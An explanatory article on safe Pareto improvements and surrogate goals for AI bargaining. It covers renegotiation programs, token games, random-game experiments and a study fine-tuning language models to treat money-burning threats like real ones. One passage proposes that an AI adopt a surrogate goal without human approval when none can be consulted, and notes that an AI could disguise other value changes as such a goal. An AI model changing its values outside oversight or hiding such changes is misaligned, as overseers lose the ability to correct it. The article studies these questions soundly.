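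In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. By default, one demands a 50 percent share for its values, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then attempts a takeover without using the device, so they avoid the worst outcome for both.

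DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player loses nothing by offering to renegotiate if it is certain that others won't punish it for the offer. When the programs don't settle on an improvement, the other side responds as it would have to the player's default, so the player gets the same result as without the offer. When they do settle on one, the player gets at least as much. This shows only that renegotiating is never worse, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players who expect the same either way choose to renegotiate.

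### When the two sides want different improvements

The assistants' rules have to match, so the original problem can return if they disagree about which improvement to adopt, the kind of disagreement Kovařík raised. One assistant might propose the third slot while the other proposes a coin toss between the two favourites, which is worth 2 to each person on average. No meeting would then take place. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

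DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for one player without being worse for the other. The players need to use the same rule, but they have little reason to argue over which one, because a player who dislikes the rule can narrow its set to get the result it would have sought under another.

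A program's set can also depend on the other program. Suppose player 1 hopes for a payoff above 1 but would rather have the third slot than no meeting. If it always accepted the third slot, the selection rule might pick that slot even against an opponent who would have agreed to something better for player 1. So player 1 adds the third slot to its set only against opponents with whom its payoff would otherwise be 1 or less.

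The resulting guarantee is based on the least each player gets in any efficient outcome of the game. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are the two favourite slots and lotteries between them, and the least either person gets from these is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to extend its set far enough for both to get at least this minimum. So neither player does worse than if it had conceded everything to the other.

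The guarantee stops there because offering more could leave a player worse off. If player 1 also offered the coin toss, an opponent who would have accepted player 1's favourite slot might hold out for the toss. The opponent has no such reason to hold out if it can get only what it would get by conceding completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players with certain beliefs won't go beyond the minimum. In the meeting example, they may therefore end up with 1 each, although the coin toss would give them 2 each on average.

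Besides exact access to each other's code, the proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently. It also assumes that each player is certain the other won't respond to a larger set by making a harmful change to its own. The argument for this last assumption is that the other player would gain nothing by doing so.

DiGiovanni's agenda raises two doubts about that argument. One is that a player may look only at whether its opponent uses safe improvements, perhaps because it fears that others could exploit it if it paid attention to finer details. Such a player might not use safe improvements itself and might bargain harder with everyone who does.

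The other doubt, which DiGiovanni credits to Lukas Finnveden, is that the program used for the proof offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, however hard that opponent bargains. The opponent therefore risks little by asking for more.

We can see the effect in the attack game. The least that A gets in an efficient outcome is 4, and the least that B gets is 0. They would get these payoffs if A yielded and B destroyed the 6 it had gained. Suppose B isn't sure whether A's default is to retaliate or to yield. Without a fallback, B gets −5 if it attacks an A that retaliates, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that A yields is above 5/11. If A offers the fallback unconditionally, B gets 0 instead of −5, so attacking is worthwhile if there is any chance that A will yield.

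A could apparently fix this by offering the fallback only if B bargained no harder with A than it would have without the offer. If B attacked because of the fallback, it would then lose the fallback. DiGiovanni thinks this should work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

### Playing for tokens

Players who can make binding agreements could instead replace the whole game with a less dangerous copy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe doing this with token games. In a token game, the players choose between symbols, for example by writing them down and revealing them at the same time. The symbols matter only because the players have committed to act in the real game according to the symbols they choose.

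One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra option, Concede. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so we can assume it won't concede. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can take advantage of this if they can pay each other. They agree to play the following token game instead.

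| | Token dare | Token swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v in the four outcomes without Concede has become 0.5v + 2.5, halfway between v and 5. No payoff in those outcomes was above 5, so the change leaves nobody worse off.

The players produce the new payoffs as follows. If only player 1 chooses token dare, player 1 really dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 gives 3 of its 8 to player 2. The transfer is 5 if only player 2 chooses token dare, and 4 if both choose token swerve. If both choose token dare, they draw lots so that both really dare with probability 5/12 and both really swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2.

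Halving a player's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change how the player ranks its options, even under uncertainty. The players should therefore choose between the tokens just as they would have chosen between daring and swerving. If each would have dared one time in six, which is an equilibrium of the original game, each now chooses the corresponding token just as often, and its average payoff rises from about 2.7 to about 3.8.

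The players don't have to agree about what would have happened. Suppose each is sure that it would have dared while the other swerved. Each then expects 5, so it would turn down a coin toss between the two favourable outcomes, which is worth only 3. But it has no reason to turn down the token game, where it still expects 5. If it has any doubt, it expects to gain from the token game.

Removing the risk of a crash altogether would make the improvement unsafe, just as using the true payoffs would have done in the Demand Game. If two token dares gave each player 4, both would choose token dare, and a player who would otherwise have got 5 would get only 4.

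So the players must be prepared to go through with the lottery. After two token dares, both would rather swerve and get 3 each than draw lots for an average of −2. But if they expect to change the agreement at that point, token dare is never worse than token swerve and sometimes better, so the risk of a crash no longer deters them from choosing it. A token game therefore needs a commitment that the players can't renegotiate, even when they all want to.

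Unlike the Demand Game's instructions, it doesn't require anyone to act on false payoffs. Each player can choose its token according to its original values.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can burn money, which can make an improvement possible even though it only destroys value. In one example, an improvement must raise player 1's payoff in a certain outcome from 4 to 5 and leave player 2's at 0. No way of acting gives the players exactly these payoffs, but they can get 5 each, and player 2 can commit to burning its 5. If player 2 kept the money, that outcome would become more attractive to it, and it might play differently. The players can also sell an outsider a security whose value depends on the tokens. Under very mild assumptions, this makes some improvement possible in essentially every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

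### Better than the default, but not than everything else

An agent that has found a safe improvement may still have a better option. In the example of B's threat, suppose A could commit never to give in. B finds out with probability q and then makes no threat, so A keeps its 10. Otherwise B makes the threat, A refuses, and A ends up with −10. The commitment's expected value to A is 20q − 10. At q = 0.9 this is 8, more than the 0.5 A gets by default or the 6.5 it gets by redirecting the threat.

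Oesterheld and Conitzer's new instructions are safe only relative to one default, under which the delegates play the real game as well as they can. The principals could give many other instructions, and some of these might be better still, so showing that an improvement beats the default doesn't explain why anyone would choose it. Oesterheld raised this general problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and DiGiovanni's agenda restates it.

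One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves every strategy an agent might start with. The agent can then apply the change to its best alternative, whatever that is. Renegotiation programs have this form because any program can serve as the default. But knowing that it will apply the change may affect which strategy the agent starts with.

Suppose q is only 0.4. Without a surrogate, never giving in is worth −2 to A, so A would do better to give in seven times in ten and get 0.5. If A can instead count on B to threaten to burn money, A keeps its 10 by never giving in, whether or not B makes the threat, and averages 6.5 by giving in seven times in ten. The surrogate therefore makes never giving in A's best choice. B expected 2.9 from its threat before and can now only lose 2 or get nothing, so it has a reason to keep making real threats. Kovařík's merchant had the same problem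 with his caravans and the bandits' toy guns.

### Two tests for unchanged demands

B will want to know that the improvement hasn't made A more demanding or more stubborn. DiGiovanni's agenda provisionally defines two standards for this. A's strategy is participation-independent if A would have made the same demands if B hadn't taken part in the improvement. It is foreknowledge-independent if A would have made the same demands if A had known beforehand that B wouldn't take part.

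An agent can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose A demands 60 percent of something whether or not B takes part in the scheme, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that B wouldn't. If B stays out and demands 50 percent, the demands total 110 percent and a real conflict follows. A would have avoided this conflict if it hadn't wrongly expected B to take part.

The argument for participation independence is that if A makes the same demands whether or not B joins, joining leaves B's bargaining position no worse than refusing would. In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, A can't respond to B's choice of program when choosing its own, so A's strategy is automatically participation independent.

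But the standard seems too weak to deal with the worry about stubbornness. Suppose that, before learning whether B will use the surrogate, A commits never to give in. Its strategy is participation-independent, yet A would have given in seven times in ten if it had known that B would threaten real harm. Foreknowledge independence rules this out. It also protects people who never join the scheme, because A treats them as it would have if it couldn't rely on the improvement. DiGiovanni is less sure of the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence, and the agenda lists whether it is necessary as an open problem.

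### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

A surrogate goal can solve this problem if A adopts it before deciding how stubborn to be. At q = 0.4, A with the surrogate goal assigns a value of −2 to never giving in and 0.5 to giving in seven times in ten, just as it would if B were threatening real harm. Because it prefers the second option, it chooses to give in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal.

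If A decides how stubborn to be before adopting the surrogate goal, it compares 10 with 6.5 and commits to never giving in. Adopting the goal afterwards doesn't undo that commitment. Oesterheld likewise thinks an agent should adopt surrogate goals before deciding whether to make other commitments. How much the order matters may depend on which standard of independence B insists on, since a strategy chosen too early can still be participation-independent.

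If A keeps its original values, doing things in the right order can't help it in the same way, because it never cares about the burning. It has to work out how stubborn it would have been without the surrogate, stick to that level, and convince B that it has done so. An updateless A may have good reason to do this, since B will redirect its threats only if it expects A to show this restraint. But B then has to verify what A would have chosen in other circumstances, which may be unnecessary if A adopts a surrogate goal early enough.

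The need to act early is in tension with the danger of commitment races. DiGiovanni adds that safe improvements might be harder to arrange when one side commits first, so an agent that waits too long could lose the chance. The existing proofs don't settle this, because they assume the sides commit independently. Unpublished work suggests the main argument may not need that assumption, but DiGiovanni says this needs more careful checking.

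Developers of AI systems might also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who try to prevent misalignment by strictly forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing the AI to adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it can't consult a human.

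DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. The risk depends on how reliably the AI can tell a surrogate goal from other changes to its values. An AI that wanted different values for some other reason could try to pass them off as a surrogate goal. The ban by itself wouldn't stop an AI from following a concession-equivalent policy or using a renegotiation program, since neither changes its values. The AI would still have to show the other side that it wasn't bargaining harder as a result.

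## Tests in random games and in language models

A safe improvement is useful only if it exists in the game and the players can carry it out. Recent experiments have measured how often random games have a safe improvement and tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one.

### How often random games have an improvement

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, so the two players' payoffs in each outcome add up to 1 on average. They then deleted every action that was worse than another of the same player's actions no matter what the opponent did, repeated this until none were left, and looked for safe improvements on the reduced games.

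They compared three agreements the players could make. The players could settle on one outcome, or one lottery, that was at least as good for both as anything that might otherwise have happened. They could instead give their delegates altered utility functions, as in the Demand Game, or play a token game. The table shows how many games had an improvement of each kind and how much the best one added to the players' total payoff, assuming every outcome of the reduced game was equally likely.

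| What the players agree on | Games with an improvement | Average gain | Games, if players can pay each other | Average gain, if players can pay each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altered utility functions | 6.4% | 0.042 | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| A token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 46.3% | 0.151 |

(The averages seem to count a game without an improvement as a gain of zero.)

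Without payments, each method works in fewer than one game in ten. Altered utility functions do slightly worse than agreeing on an outcome, probably because the delegates have to play the original game's actions, while the players can agree on a lottery. If delegates can treat copies of one action as different actions, the share of games in which altered utility functions work rises from 6.4 to 7.4 percent. So the gap between altered utility functions and token games depends on which outcomes each method allows the players to reach, and is not evidence that policies work better than changed values.

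Payments help token games far more than they help the other methods. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a lopsided game of Chicken as an example. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither player has an action to delete, so altered utility functions can't improve this game. But the players' payoffs add up to 7 if only player 1 dares, and to 6 if only player 2 does. Suppose they play a token game and only player 2 chooses the token for daring. In the real game, they can then have only player 1 dare, and player 1 can transfer 4 of its 6 to player 2. Player 2 gets 5, the same as if only it had dared, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 1.

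With suitable lotteries and payments in the other cases, each of player 1's payoffs v becomes 0.8v + 1.2, while player 2's stay the same. Player 1 gets −6 instead of −9 after a crash and 3.6 instead of 3 if both swerve, and it still gets 6 in its best outcome. These changes give neither player a reason to choose differently.

Player 2 gains nothing from this arrangement. Token games with payments could likewise help only one player in 33 percent of the random games. They could help both in about 13 percent, compared with 12 percent for altered utility functions with payments. Most of the advantage of token games therefore depends on someone agreeing to a change that doesn't benefit them. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players agree in such cases, but a real player might ask for a share of the gain. Player 1 couldn't promise player 2 a fixed fee without risking a loss, because player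 1 would end up with less than 6 in the outcome where it would have got 6 anyway.

Payments also give the players more to disagree about. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests, both players could gain but preferred different improvements in 8.4 percent of games when they used token games with payments, and in only 0.2 percent when they used altered utility functions without payments. In such games, if one player got its favourite improvement, the other could still get, on average, 46 percent of its largest possible gain with altered utility functions, 15 percent with token games, and 9 percent with token games and payments.

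If we assume that players also never choose an action that is worse than some random mixture of their other actions, more actions can be deleted. The share of games with an improvement rises from 9.0 to 13.5 percent for token games, and from 46.3 to 51.6 percent for token games with payments. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution instead gave similar results.

The experiments also suggest that finding altered utility functions is practical in small games, even though the general problem is NP-complete. A standard search was fast enough for games with up to nine actions per player. The main run, which covered all the methods, took about 17 hours on a laptop.

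The experiments are better evidence about how the methods compare with one another than about how many real conflicts have a safe improvement. The 46 percent figure comes from games with payoffs drawn independently at random, which isn't how payoffs arise in wars or extortion. The people in those conflicts may also be unable to make the binding agreements that these methods need.

### Teaching a language model to respond to a harmless threat

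In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money. They wanted a model to be exactly as likely to give in to a threatener who threatens to burn their own money as to one who makes an equally costly threat against the model's user.

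Oesterheld and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner called David to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They asked the model whether the target should give in and collected 20 answers for each scenario.

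In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so they treated ordinary and surrogate threats alike without having a surrogate goal. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones, which made the test just as uninformative. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore told the models to give in to threats that were harmful and credible enough, and to ignore empty or silly ones. This means the "normal" behaviour they tried to preserve was partly a result of their instructions.

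They tested four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which pair the surrogate version of a scenario with answers to the ordinary version.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a text contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step is a separate conversation.
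- The same procedure can use a model that has been fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The model was fine-tuned on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. The training answers didn't have to mention surrogate goals. In the simplest version, they were the model's own answers to ordinary threats, which worked better than answers from the more powerful GPT-4. The model was also trained to give its usual answers to ordinary threats and to refuse pointless threats.

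### How closely the responses matched

Oesterheld and colleagues compared how often a model gave in to each surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the matching ordinary threat. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. Chance alone can inflate this average. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to either threat, 20 answers to each will produce an average squared difference of 0.025, which is the square of a gap of about 16 percentage points. They therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise, so some of their results are below zero.

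Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure barely changed the responses to ordinary threats, and neither made models noticeably more willing to give in to pointless threats. The prompt did change the responses to ordinary threats, and its effect on models' willingness to give in to pointless ones varied from model to model.

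Even a small mismatch can matter to a threatener. In the earlier example, A gives in 70 percent of the time and B expects 2.9 from either threat. If A gave in to the burning threat only 67 percent of the time, B would expect 2.69 from it and would do better by threatening real harm. At 73 percent, B would expect 3.11, which could attract new threats.

A low average error is encouraging, but it can hide larger mismatches in some scenarios. A threatener could look for scenarios in which the model gives in to burning threats unusually often, so anyone relying on the method would also need to know about the worst cases.

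### Side effects when nobody makes a threat

The surrogate goal was meant to have no effect on a model's choices when nobody makes a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. In 950 of them the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 someone intends to burn the money, often as performance art. In each scenario, the model chooses between trying to save the money and doing something else.

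The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The prompt changed them by a little over 5 percent when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and by more than 10 percent when they didn't. For fine-tuned models the change was about 9 percent. (These percentages are rough conversions from squared differences.)

The three-step procedure has an advantage here because if the model finds no surrogate threat in a text, it answers the original text with no mention of surrogate goals. Its behaviour can therefore change only if it mistakes something else for a surrogate threat.

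The figure for fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The fine-tuned models in this test also received the prompt about surrogate goals, which may have caused some of the change. And a squared difference doesn't show direction, so we can't tell from the 9 percent whether the models became more or less keen to save money from burning.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure did little or no harm to performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but the prompt didn't have this effect on GPT-4.

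### Whether this compares values with policies

These results could be read as a comparison of the two routes. Fine-tuning changes the model, which resembles a change of disposition. The three-step procedure leaves the model unchanged and adds a rule for handling certain threats, which is like a concession-equivalent policy. On this reading, changing the disposition gave a slightly closer match, while the policy had fewer side effects.

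But Oesterheld and colleagues measured only the models' behavior. A fine-tuned model might have come to treat burnt money as bad, or it might just have learned to answer one kind of text as if it were another. Either change would produce the same answers in these tests.

The model in the three-step procedure also differs from an agent that knowingly follows a policy, because in the last step it sees only an ordinary threat and doesn't know that the real threat was harmless to its user. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps partly because a model that knew this might be less willing to give in. Withholding the information removes the temptation to reconsider, which is a problem for an A that keeps its original values. An updateless A, however, would know that the threat was harmless and give in anyway. The procedure is like hiring a negotiator without telling her what the other side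 has really threatened, and it works only as long as whoever runs it doesn't interfere.

### Old models and no opponents

The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step procedure is also weaker than the ranking makes it look. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. With the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and gave valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The good results for the three-step procedure therefore come mainly from other models, so some of the difference between the methods may be due to the models used.

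All the models tested are now old. The prompt's poor performance seems the result most likely to change, since newer models are generally better at following complicated instructions. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda describes current models as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. This is an informal impression, and a model might follow a rule about burning money without understanding the theory behind it.

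A more basic limitation is that the models had no opponents. The scenarios specified the threat in advance, so nobody had to choose between threatening the user and burning money, or decide whether to believe that a model had the surrogate goal. The experiment therefore can't show whether a surrogate goal would redirect threats. It also didn't test Kovařík's worry that people would send out more stubborn agents once conflict became less harmful, because Oesterheld and colleagues used each model's existing willingness to give in as the target.

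The right response was also easy to identify in these scenarios, because each surrogate threat had one ordinary counterpart and the target could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, a company facing a negative advertising campaign might reply with positive advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent reply to a threat to burn money would be. An ordinary threat might also involve a third party whom burning money wouldn't affect. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat.

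Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans related tests of whether models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, fail to suggest a safe improvement when one would clearly help, or mistake something else for one. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for these tests and what should count as a clear failure. The Center intends to start with simple demonstrations and later study negotiations between AI agents, which could include opponents that choose their own threats. It warns that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and that results from current systems may not carry over to future ones.
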